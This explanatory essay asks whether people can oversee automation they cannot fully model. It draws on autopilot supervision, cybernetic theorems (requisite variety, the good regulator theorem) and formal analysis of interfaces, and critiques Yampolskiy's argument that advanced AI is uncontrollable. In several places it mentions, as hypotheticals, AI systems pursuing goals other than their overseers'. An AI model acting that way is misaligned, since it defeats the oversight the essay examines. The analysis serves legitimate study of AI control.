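# Can people keep oversight of an automated system they cannot fully model?

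## The question and the comparison with an autopilot

In supervised automation, a machine does most of a task while a person watches it and takes over when it fails. Airliners and cars with cruise control work this way, and many plans for keeping AI systems safe depend on something similar. The overseer is the person or system that watches an automated system and can correct, stop or replace it. An operator runs a machine directly by giving it commands, and is often its overseer too. People disagree about how much an overseer has to understand. Some machines work in ways that the people responsible for them cannot follow, and it is an open question whether those people are still in charge in any useful sense.

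A pilot monitoring an autopilot is the standard example. It is convenient because regulators have written down in detail who does what in a cockpit.

### What an autopilot does and when the pilot takes over

An autopilot steers towards numbers that the pilot gives it. *Automated Flight Control*, a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft, describes a computer called the flight director, which works out the movement the aircraft needs, and electromechanical devices called servos, which move the control surfaces. To fly due west, the pilot turns a knob to 270 degrees and engages the heading mode. The flight director uses the current heading and bank angle to work out which way and how far to turn, and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. The servos then roll the aircraft into the turn. Other modes hold an altitude, climb or descend at a set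 rate, or follow a route from the navigation computer.

Within a mode, an autopilot does only what that mode specifies. In heading mode, it holds the selected heading until the fuel runs out, regardless of the programmed route. If the pilot selects a faster climb than the engine can sustain, the autopilot keeps raising the nose until the aircraft reaches that rate or the wing stalls, because most autopilots of this kind cannot control engine power. Some modes also change automatically. During a climb to 7,000 feet, the autopilot can switch from climbing to holding altitude as the aircraft reaches that height. A pilot who adjusts a setting during this short switch usually cancels it, and the aircraft keeps climbing past 7,000 feet.

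This leaves the pilot with what the handbook calls a managerial role. The pilot chooses the targets, checks on a display that the intended mode has engaged, watches whether the aircraft follows, and stays ready to fly by hand. The FAA warns pilots not to "help" an engaged autopilot by pushing on the controls, because the autopilot may trim the aircraft against them, which has caused more than a few crashes.

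On an airliner, two pilots share the work, one as "pilot flying" and the other as "pilot monitoring". According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines, the pilot flying is always controlling the airplane, whether the automation is on or off. "Controlling" here refers more to responsibility than to manual flying. The FAA has estimated that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

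Many handovers are deliberate. Pilots fly the first 500 feet of the climb by hand unless the airline has permission to engage the autopilot sooner. When an autopilot does something unexpected, the handbook advises pilots to disengage it and leave it off until the cause is clear. In other handovers, the autopilot disconnects on its own. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guidance article for flight crews, lists triggers including an internal failure, a jammed control surface, a low-speed warning and a push on the controls that contradicts the autopilot's own input. It advises pilots to be ready to hand fly in every phase of flight, so that a disconnection alone does not create an emergency. Control can also pass from one pilot to the other. If the pilot flying ignores two successive challenges from the pilot monitoring, the pilot monitoring announces the change and takes the controls.

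Designers have to make all this possible. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, a design rule in the US federal code, requires a quick disconnect control on both control wheels, a display of the current mode, and a warning in both light and sound when the autopilot disengages. It also requires that no malfunction create a hazardous deviation from the flight path, assuming the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". Much of the difficulty of supervising machines is in starting that correction soon enough.

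### Armstrong's autopilot problem

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, named the difficulty in a short post of 13 May 2013, "The autopilot problem: driving without experience", which is listed under the *Autonomous Vehicles* tag on the discussion forum LessWrong. *The autopilot problem*, by Armstrong, Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), covered the subject in a publication on the systemic risks of modelling. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already set out much of the idea in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983.

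Armstrong observes that when a machine fails, people who were paired with it often perform worse than people who had been doing the whole task themselves. The post gives three factors. Complacency is checking automation less because it has been reliable so far. The overseer trusts the instruments and stops making basic sanity checks. Deskilling is losing the ability to do or judge a task after automation has taken it over, as when pilots get little practice at flying because the autopilot does most of it. Finally, when the machine fails, the overseer lacks situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

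The factors make each other worse. An overseer who has stopped checking learns about the failure late, has to work out what led up to it from instruments that may be wrong, and must then do by hand a job that the machine had never failed at. Armstrong adds that the overseer typically gets the blame. Worse automation can therefore lead to better oversight, because people will watch a system closely, and come to know it, if it fails one time in ten.

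Armstrong then applies the argument to AI designs that keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person's decision is part of how the system operates. These are tool AIs, which provide analysis or plans and leave the acting to people; oracle AIs, which only answer questions; and, to a lesser extent, reduced-impact AIs, which would be designed to change the world as little as possible. All of them rely on a person to catch mistakes. Armstrong advises planning that person's role so that it preserves their skill, and never counting on them to be free of error.

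The post offers little evidence. Its examples are cruise control, satellite navigation, aircraft and trading algorithms, and one commenter pointed out that only the cruise-control case compares people plus automation with people alone. The others describe automation failing while a person supervised it, but people fail without automation too. Other commenters proposed a remedy from factory inspection, where managers can add marked defective parts to the line to keep inspectors alert, then remove any the inspectors miss. Airport security does something similar with images of guns in X-rayed bags. This method also measures how attentive the inspectors are, though it is harder to see how it could be used on a passenger flight, where someone would have to stage false engine trouble.

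The most important reply in the comments argues that the problem is limited to a transition period. While people do the whole task, they keep the skills they need in an emergency. Once the machine can handle everything a fully trained person could, losing those skills does no harm, because a trained person couldn't have prevented the remaining failures either. During the transition, an early self-driving car might manage everything except an oddly laid-out construction zone, and then it matters a great deal whether the person in the driver's seat is drunk or blind, or has never driven. By this reasoning, the worst cases are tasks with long transitions.

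This seems right about skill. It is less convincing about oversight in general, because it relies on everyone agreeing about what the machine should do. People agree that a car should arrive without hitting anything, but an overseer may also be there to notice when a highly competent system is pursuing the wrong goal, and that job is still needed as the system becomes more competent.

### Oversight and control

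So far "overseeing" has meant everything from watching a dial to taking the controls. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found that people in regulation and research are also imprecise, often using "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They proposed to distinguish the words by timing and level. In their account, control is operational. It happens before or during use and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to avoid the next one. For example, a pilot who presses the disconnect button exercises control, while the people who collect reports of accidents and near misses exercise oversight.

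Oversight and control overlap, and an overseer who watches a machine and can also stop it needs some of each. Manheim and Homewood use "active oversight" for watching a running system and intervening, and they accept that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs a means of control. They also describe a factory line with a human inspector. A manager can treat the inspector as overseeing an automated line, or treat the line and the inspector as one system with a human in the loop, and both descriptions fit.

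The two conditions that Manheim and Homewood attach to active oversight are more useful than the boundary itself. The overseer must understand the system and its outputs well enough to detect a failure, and must be able to act before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection fails the second condition because it runs too fast for anyone to intervene. Code from language models raises difficulties with the first. Engineers can test the code or prove things about it, but real-time human oversight of the changes means little, because even the developers of a complex system very often do not understand what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood see only a veneer of oversight when a person's whole job is to approve what the computer has already determined.

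Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the person's aims rather than the machine's actions. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a win in a fair lottery, which nobody can bring about reliably. To be in control, a person must be able to set and change goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need requisite variety, which means enough different responses to match the disturbances they meet, and the parts of whatever they rely on must have goals that fit the larger one. Control also has levels, so a pilot who engages the autopilot gives up second-by-second control of pitch but keeps control of where the flight goes.

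That definition fits the FAA's position that a pilot is controlling an airplane while the autopilot steers it, but it is too broad for the question of oversight. A passenger who buys a ticket to Denver sets a goal and reliably achieves it, and so counts as in control, but could do nothing if the aircraft turned the wrong way. Chin and colleagues intend their definition to be broad, and hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without direct control over AI systems. That may be true, but the passenger has control only as long as someone else oversees the flight.

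### Four things that "understanding the machine" can mean

Manheim and Homewood make understanding a condition of oversight, but "understanding" covers at least four kinds of knowledge. A pilot has much more of some kinds than of others.

A pilot can do the job with only an outline of the autopilot's internal workings, which include the circuits, the code and the calculation that turns a heading error into a bank angle. The FAA wants airline pilots to understand how automated systems work, but the skills it asks them to demonstrate mostly concern the systems' behaviour: reading the mode display correctly, anticipating what a mode will do, and reacting when the wrong mode appears.

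A machine's behaviour is what it does, given its state and the pilot's commands. A system model is a complete description of that behaviour in every state. A mental model is what the operator believes about the behaviour, and it is usually much simpler. The FAA guidance describes monitoring as a comparison between the pilot's mental model and the instruments, in which any mismatch should lead to a correction. The mental model therefore has to be accurate about whatever the pilot is checking, but it can be far from complete.

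Pilots also learn the known limits within which an autopilot works. Many flight manuals discourage or prohibit altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence, and every aircraft has a climb rate that its engine cannot sustain. The FAA concedes that nobody can train pilots for every malfunction. It asks them instead to recognise the results of a failure and to make "reasonableness checks", which means asking whether an output looks plausible given everything else they know.

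"Everything else" mostly means the weather, the fuel, other traffic, the clearance from air traffic control and the purpose of the flight. An autopilot in heading mode receives almost none of this information, so it will hold its heading until the fuel runs out. The pilot may know little about how the flight director does its calculations, but only the pilot can use this information to judge when to turn back.

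Official advice tends not to distinguish between these kinds of knowledge. Manheim and Homewood's list of what overseers generally need includes inputs and outputs, design and components, interactions between subsystems, and how the system responds to different kinds of change. The FAA handbook cites unnamed studies in which pilots who learned how a system works coped better with situations outside their training than pilots who memorised the button presses. They also moved more easily between manufacturers and remembered procedures longer after a gap in practice. These findings are a reason to want more understanding, but they don't show how much is enough.

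### Two claims about what an overseer must know

A common claim is that nobody can oversee what they cannot model. In its weak form, the claim is that an overseer needs some model of the system; in its strong form, the overseer needs a complete one. An argument for the weak form can easily be mistaken for an argument for the strong one. Manheim and Homewood appeal to control theory, in which controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They conclude that designing controls to limit failures becomes impossible once the context changes or the machine's scope of action is unbounded. But pilots oversee autopilots without anything like a system model, which counts against at least the strong form. A defender of the strong form can reply that engineers studied and tested the autopilot beforehand, so the pilot relies on their understanding. It is harder to say whether an overseer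 can manage without a complete model or anyone who can supply one.

The other claim is that running a machine requires understanding its wider context. On this view, someone who knew every line of the autopilot's code but nothing about the weather or the fuel would be unfit to run the flight. The dispute is over how much of the context the overseer must know. Pilots do not know everything about the airspace and rely on controllers for part of it, so the claim is incomplete without an account of which facts the overseer must know personally.

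Both claims become pressing when an AI system is more capable than its overseer. A human-level controller is an overseer, human or AI, that reasons about as well as a skilled person. It may be unable to follow such a system's workings or predict its behaviour, and may have no engineer to ask who can. The system may also have more information about the wider situation than its overseer does, which would remove the clearest advantage a pilot has over an autopilot. This is one of several places where the comparison with aircraft weakens.

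## Theorems on whether a regulator must model what it regulates

The claim that nobody can oversee what they cannot model has a mathematical version. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and particularly from the work of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In Ashby's work, a regulator is anything that keeps something else within acceptable limits despite disturbances. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, and a pilot regulates an aircraft's path. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, having too few possible responses limits what a regulator can achieve. Ashby and Roger Conant later published a theorem that, according to its title, shows that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Writers on AI cite both results, often to support stronger claims than Ashby and Conant proved.

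### The law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated regulation as a game. A disturbance arrives, the regulator responds, and the two together fix the outcome. Here is a small game with four disturbances, four responses and four outcomes, a to d:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | a | b | c | d |
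| Disturbance 2 | b | a | d | c |
| Disturbance 3 | c | d | a | b |
| Disturbance 4 | d | c | b | a |

Suppose the target is outcome a. A regulator with all four responses can always reach it by meeting each disturbance with the response of the same number. Without response 4, it cannot get a from disturbance 4, so at least two outcomes will occur. With only responses 1 and 2, it can get a from the first two disturbances and c from the others. With a single response, all four outcomes occur, so the regulator does not narrow the range of outcomes at all.

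No outcome appears twice in the same column of this table. If the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, it therefore gets two different outcomes. It follows that the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. "Variety" is the number of distinct possibilities, usually in bits, which are logarithms to base 2. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

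V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Four disturbances have a variety of 2 bits. Four responses also have 2 bits, which leaves 0 bits of variety in the outcomes, meaning a single outcome. Two responses have 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit, or two outcomes. Three responses have about 1.58 bits, which leaves at least 0.42 bits, or about 1.3 outcomes. The number of outcomes must be whole, so the regulator can't reduce it below two.

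When some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy replaces the count. The entropy H of a set of possibilities is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each, and it is low when one possibility dominates. If the columns still contain no repeats, then

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) + H(response given disturbance) − H(response)

The middle term is zero for a regulator that always meets the same disturbance with the same response. It is positive for one that acts partly at random, which wastes some of its variety. If disturbance 1 occurs 70 percent of the time and the other three 10 percent each, the disturbances have an entropy of 1.36 bits instead of 2, and a regulator with only responses 1 and 2 can get outcome a in 80 percent of cases. Its shortage of responses matters less because the disturbances it can't handle are rare.

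A regulator does not have to counter all the variety itself. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference entry on Ashby's principle, subtracts a further term for buffering, the passive reduction of variety. For example, thick walls absorb much of the change in outdoor temperature before a thermostat has to respond.

The law depends mostly on the condition that no outcome repeats within a column, and many real controls break it. An autopilot's disconnect button turns many different faults into the same situation, in which the pilot flies by hand. In a table for that button, the column for pressing it would show the same outcome in every row, so the pilot wouldn't need to tell the faults apart. Ashby also required only that outcomes stay within an acceptable set, so a regulator can ignore any difference between disturbances that never takes the outcome outside that set.

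Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a limited tautology and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways to build a controller. That seems fair, because the law is a counting argument and is only as informative as the table it is applied to. Someone who applies it to a new case has to show that the case lacks a response that handles many disturbances at once.

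### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator has and implies little about what the regulator must know. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to settle what it must know in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They wanted to make modelling compulsory rather than optional, both for engineers and in theories of the brain.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in some state S, and each possible state has a fixed probability. At an airport, S might include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The regulator, here the control tower, takes an action R, and a conditional distribution p(R|S) gives the probability of each action in each state. The state and the action together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy H(Z), a measure of how much the outcome varies, is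 as low as possible.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Suppose that over all states z₁ has a probability of 0.5, z₂ has 0.3 and a third outcome has 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. If the regulator now produces z₁ more often in that state, so that the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy falls to 1.37 bits. Making two probabilities more unequal in this way always lowers entropy. The original regulator was therefore not optimal, and an optimal one must produce a single outcome in each state.

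An optimal regulator could still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby regard as unnecessary complexity. Their theorem is only that the simplest optimal regulator picks one action for each state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator can be a model of a system without carrying any information about it. Suppose a photographer's darkroom has a window shutter that stays closed whatever the weather. The room is always dark, so the entropy of the outcome is zero, the lowest possible value. The shutter counts as a model of the weather because its position is a function of the weather, one that assigns "closed" to every condition. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*,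 a 2024 post that works through the proof, gives the constant regulator as a reason not to read the theorem as a result about models at all. The post also borrows Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. This thermostat is a good regulator too, because entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, not whether anyone wants it.

The theorem becomes stronger when the column condition from requisite variety also holds, meaning that no outcome repeats within a column. A regulator that still achieves a single outcome must then respond differently to every disturbance, so anyone who saw the response could work out which disturbance had occurred. But the regulator might be only a four-line list of what to do in each case. Such a list doesn't describe how the system works or what would happen if the regulator acted differently, so it is far from the system model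 that the strong claim about oversight requires.

### Wentworth's repair

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as needlessly complex. The "every" in their title is therefore wrong, as the mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth both pointed out in blog posts, according to *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth also objected that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly. Under that assumption, a device that just copies the state to its output also qualifies as a "model", however complicated the system is.

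Wentworth first gave the regulator some observations X in place of the state S. If X is enough to work out S, the simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly like one that first works out S and then acts on S alone. If X leaves some doubt, the regulator's action depends on the posterior, the probabilities of the different states after seeing X. In this version the regulator maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy, so it aims at outcomes that somebody values. The result still only shows equivalence in behaviour, so a regulator might choose the same actions without ever working out S internally.

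Wentworth's argument for a model inside the regulator separates the time of observing from the time of acting. Suppose someone inspects a runway at noon, writes a note, and has to answer a request that evening using only the note. The inspection provides evidence about ice and the landing lights. If every possible request comes from a pilot who wants to land in daylight, the note can leave out the lights. If some pilots may want to land after dark, the note has to cover both. And if the inspector should grant some possible request at a 30 percent chance of ice but refuse it at 40 percent, the note must distinguish 30 from 40.

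Wentworth's theorem generalises this. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M, later receives information Y that determines which task it faces, and then acts. If M is the shortest sufficient summary, it does not distinguish observations that lead to the same posterior over the system's state, because they call for the same plan. It must distinguish any that lead to different posteriors, since these call for different actions in at least one possible task. M therefore contains exactly the posterior, in some encoding, which can reasonably be called a model.

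The theorem requires four conditions: the regulator acts optimally, information arrives in stages, the regulator has reason to store as little as possible, and the possible tasks are varied enough that every difference between posteriors eventually matters. A pilot partly meets these conditions, since much of what a pilot tracks during a quiet flight is useful only because nobody knows which emergency, if any, will come. But an overseer who can only let a machine run or stop it faces a narrow range of tasks and needs only a much cruder summary. The theorem also concerns the system's probable state, which an overseer can estimate well without knowing the mechanism behind it. How small a mental model of one particular machine can be is a separate problem, for which there are more exact methods.

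### The thermostat, and models too small to notice

An ordinary room thermostat seems to contradict the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, but it contains no information about the weather, the walls or the heater. In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway argued that the theorem does not apply to thermostats, because a thermostat measures the outcome Z and not the state S. Kennaway extended this argument to every control system that measures the variable it controls.

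A regulator that measures the result it controls does not have to model the causes. Kennaway pointed out that a regulator without a thermometer would need information about the outside temperature, how well the walls conduct heat, the heater's power, the number of people and pets in the room, and the temperature of the neighbouring rooms. A thermostat needs none of this because it measures the room's temperature, and it would work just as well if someone replaced the heater with one twice as powerful.

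Other commenters replied that the feedback loop can be unrolled into a series of time steps, each of which fits the theorem's diagram, and that the theorem is about optimal regulators, while a thermostat is merely good enough. Conant and Ashby had already considered this kind of feedback, which they called error-controlled regulation and thought primitive and inferior. Information about a disturbance reaches the regulator only through the change already caused in the outcome, so some variation always remains. Ashby gave the example of a heated water bath, which cannot respond to a person approaching with a cold flask until the water cools. By contrast, when a stream of icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin register the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

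This difference matters more for oversight than the theorem does. An overseer who notices small errors quickly and can tolerate them needs hardly any model, because they can use each error to see what to correct. If the first error could be disastrous, the overseer has to act on causes and warning signs, which requires some knowledge of what causes what. How much an overseer needs to understand therefore depends a good deal on how fast harm appears and whether anyone can undo it.

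In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, a result in control engineering. In its standard form, it applies to a controller that must cancel a persistent disturbance completely, even if the engineers' figures for the machine are slightly wrong. Such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. This copy can be tiny. For a car's cruise control on a long, steady hill, it is a running total of past errors, which stops changing when the error reaches zero and so holds the throttle open. To cancel a vibration of fixed frequency, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. The required model is therefore of the disturbance, and the result holds even when there is a fair amount the engineers don't know about the machine. But it rests on strong assumptions, as Virgo and colleagues note.

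Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem without such assumptions, one that would also cover the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in steps, and choose a "good set" of states that the pair should stay in. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the pair never leaves that set. They prove that this holds exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to the agent that are always consistent with what it senses and that imply its goal is always met.

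For example, suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. It switches the heater on below 22°C and off otherwise. The temperature rises by one degree per step with the heater on and falls by one degree with it off. While the heater is on, an observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19°C and 24°C, and while it is off, between 20°C and 25°C. Whatever the sensor reads next, the new belief follows from the old one, and no belief includes a temperature outside the permitted range.

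So every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the observer supplies much of it, and it may be trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has one unchanging "belief", that the door is where it should be. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model. The theorem has little practical use for an overseer, since a person who watched a machine successfully by luck, or because the machine never did anything wrong, would also count as having a model.

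### Which system an overseer of AI regulates

Anyone who applies these theorems to AI has to decide what counts as the system. If it is the AI, the overseer is the regulator and the AI's behaviour is what varies. If it is some part of the world that people care about, such as a power grid or a company's accounts, the AI may be part of the regulator.

Ashby described an arrangement in which a controller C chooses the target and a regulator R absorbs the disturbances. If R works perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbances. A pilot is in roughly this position when selecting a heading and letting the autopilot correct for gusts. C needs enough variety to specify the target, which is usually far less than the variety of the disturbances. But Ashby assumes that R obeys C. If R is an AI that might pursue some other target, its own behaviour becomes a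 disturbance that somebody also has to regulate.

Recent work on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, often leaves this choice unexamined. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for governing agents in companies, presents the good regulator theorem as a requirement that every good regulator contain a model of its system, and does not mention the theorem's conditions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses requisite variety more carefully. It argues that a one-time audit is the wrong kind of tool for overseeing a fleet of agents, because the audit responds once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper rightly presents this as an application of Ashby's idea and not as a proof.

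Chin and colleagues, who define control by people's goals, also take Conant and Ashby to have shown that a decision-maker needs a good model, but they mean a model of the environment to be influenced. That model must capture the features necessary for control, which is much less than a complete model of an AI. They also separate intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. A heater that could warm a house in a blizzard has too little effective variety if someone has set it never to run at full power. Control also depends on timing, so a thermostat that took one reading a year would fail however strong the heater was.

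From this they conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. AI can reduce the variety of human responses, for instance when people lose skills or when a firm dismisses staff because it wrongly believes software can replace them. It can also increase the variety people must deal with, for instance when courts receive masses of fabricated evidence or journals receive masses of fake submissions. People can see what has gone wrong in both cases without having to explain how a language model works internally.

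Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, their term for the fit between a subsystem's goals and those of the larger system. Rules that keep a delivery driver in line with the company's wishes also remove some of the driver's options when a road is closed. Tight restrictions likewise make an AI agent easier to oversee, but they leave more unexpected cases to the overseer, who may be less able to handle them.

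*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on what the overseer has to cover. It defines the variety of an AI system's behaviour as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the size of the range of tasks and S, between 0 and 1, is the share of that range the system can handle. For a fully capable system, reducing M from 1,023 to 63 lowers the variety from 10 bits to 6. The formula is a definition, not a measurement, but it bases the limit on the behaviour the system can show in its job rather than on its internal complexity. The paper also argues that requisite variety is consistent with experiments in which weak AI models successfully trained stronger ones. It treats these experiments as teaching, in which the weak model only has to point the strong one in a direction, whereas a guard has to cover everything the strong one might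 do.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested Ashby's requirements on language models that judge other models' answers as part of a feedback loop. The loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints in an instruction, +0.042 when it saw 63 percent of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. The partial list therefore produced about 96 percent of the improvement that the full list did. These constraints describe what the answer should be like, so the judge needed knowledge of the task but could do without knowledge of how the other model worked.

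The same study examined Ashby's observation that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits per answer, and the judges' scores carried 1.56. But when the researchers let the judges report in richer forms, the results varied with the accuracy of the reports, not the number of bits.

### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

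*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) draws the most sweeping conclusion from this material, that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The paper collects impossibility results from many fields, including undecidability in computer science. Its cybernetic argument is roughly that people cannot regulate a superintelligent system because they cannot model one, and Conant and Ashby proved that an effective regulator must model what it regulates. Yampolskiy also argues from requisite variety that, because the world presents almost endless possibilities, a safe superintelligence would have to be able to create new knowledge of any kind. He concludes that no one can control such a system, because limiting its output would take away the variety it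 needs.

The first step doesn't follow from the theorem. Conant and Ashby's result covers regulators that are both optimal and as simple as possible, and Yampolskiy quotes a later author who concedes that a regulator can be effective without being optimal. For the regulators it covers, the theorem proves that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. The closed shutter meets that condition, so the theorem doesn't show that overseeing a superintelligence requires understanding it in detail. Wentworth's version does require a real model, but under conditions that Yampolskiy doesn't argue for. That model is a set of probabilities about whichever system the overseer is trying to regulate. If that system is a power grid, Yampolskiy needs a further argument to show that the overseer must also model the inner workings of the AI.

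People may well be unable to model a superintelligence, if modeling it means predicting everything it will do. No theorem in this group proves that, though, and a person who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win.

The inference from requisite variety rests on a confusion between variety in actions and variety in outcomes. A regulator needs many responses so that it can keep the outcome within narrow limits. In Ashby's example, a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. Similarly, an AI could need an enormous range of actions and still produce only outcomes that people accept. Requisite variety gives no assurance that it would, because that depends on the AI's goals and on how well people could check them.

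Yampolskiy also gives an argument that doesn't depend on cybernetics. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. No AI can therefore follow every conceivable command, but an overseer has no need to give this one.

Other parts of the case are stronger. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby's proof that an error-controlled regulator can never be perfect, because eliminating all errors would also eliminate the information it needs to regulate. The paper also cites a result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it lower a system's entropy by at most one additional bit. An overseer who glances at a few summaries of a very active AI system can therefore make only limited corrections. Switching the system off and leaving it off takes no information, provided that the switch works and people can do without the system.

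Those limits apply to perfect control, which is what Yampolskiy demands. The paper's proofs concern safety and control with 100 percent certainty, and he holds that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. Someone who accepts that standard can reject oversight by feedback on the basis of Ashby's work alone. For anyone who would accept a low risk, the theorems don't establish how large the risk is, because that depends on which errors an AI system makes, how early they show, and what the overseer can still do about them.

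## Proofs of how much of a machine its operator must know

Suppose an airliner is climbing to 10,000 feet on autopilot. At 9,000 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to return to 8,000, and the pilot sets the new altitude. With one modern autopilot, the aircraft may descend and level off at 8,000 feet, or it may keep climbing without limit. The outcome depends on where the autopilot began its "capture", the gradual curve from a climb into level flight. If the capture began below 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to the new altitude. If it began above 8,000 feet, the autopilot abandons the capture and keeps climbing at its current rate. The starting point varies with the aircraft's climb rate, altitude and acceleration, and no display shows it.

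In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann found that this behaviour was behind an incident a crew had reported to NASA. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when controllers cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer set 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controllers asked for their altitude, which was then 28,500 feet.

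Pilots did not know the capture rule, because neither the manual nor their training mentioned it. Degani and Heymann argue that teaching it would not have been enough. To use the rule, a pilot would have had to notice when the mode changed by itself and read the altitude at that moment, because the display did not keep it. They concluded that either the display or the autopilot had to change.

Ashby's and Wentworth's theorems concern regulators in general. For a particular machine with a known set of states, researchers can calculate how much its operator has to know, and they can sometimes prove that no amount of training will be enough.

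### Correct and succinct interfaces

Degani and Heymann describe a machine as a set of states with transitions between them, some triggered by the user and others automatic. This description suits autopilots, because more than 80 percent of the code in modern flight control systems consists of logical statements, such as a rule that pressing a certain button in cruise mode starts a descent. An analyst can write the user's mental model in the same form and run it alongside the machine, so that each command or visible event triggers a transition in both.

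*A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) describes three kinds of state, and an interface is correct if this comparison never reaches any of them. In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the user believes it is in another. In a restricting state, the user could trigger a change of mode but does not know it. In an augmenting state, the user believes an action is available when it isn't. The Memphis crew were in an error state because they believed the aircraft was on its way to 24,000 feet.

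Heymann and Degani's second aim was a succinct interface, one that shows the user no more than correctness requires. What correctness requires depends on the task as well as the machine. In one of their examples, a condition C1 determines whether a machine passes through a dangerous state, such as deploying an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight. Another condition, C2, only determines whether it enters a harmless state. The user therefore needs to know about C1 but not C2.

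### A transmission with eight states

Heymann and Degani also analysed the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle. The driver chooses between low, medium and high by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. Within each level, the transmission changes gear by itself as the speed changes. The driver can hear these gear changes but cannot prevent them. Low and high have three gears each and medium has two, so the machine has eight states.

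The obvious mental model, with one state for each of the three levels, is inadequate because a driver who knows only that the vehicle is in low can't predict what pushing the lever up will do. The transmission shifts to medium if it is in the first or second low gear, but straight to high if it is in the third.

The smallest mental model that works has five states. Medium and high need one each, because the gear within them makes no difference to what the lever does. Low needs three, one for each gear. Pushing the lever up leads to medium from both first and second gear, but a driver who treated those two as the same and then heard the transmission shift up would not know whether it was now in second gear or third.

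Drivers can keep track of the gear by listening to every shift. If the manufacturer fitted a light that comes on in the third low gear, drivers would have less to remember. What an operator must know therefore depends partly on what the display shows when they act.

### Full control and the smallest mental model

Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, defined what it means for a mental model to be good enough. They divide a machine's actions into commands, which the user gives; observations, which the machine produces and the user notices; and internal actions, which the user can't see. Take any sequence of commands and observations that can bring the machine to a state m and the mental model to a state u. The mental model allows full control if, for every such sequence,

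C(u) = C(m) and O(u) ⊇ O(m)

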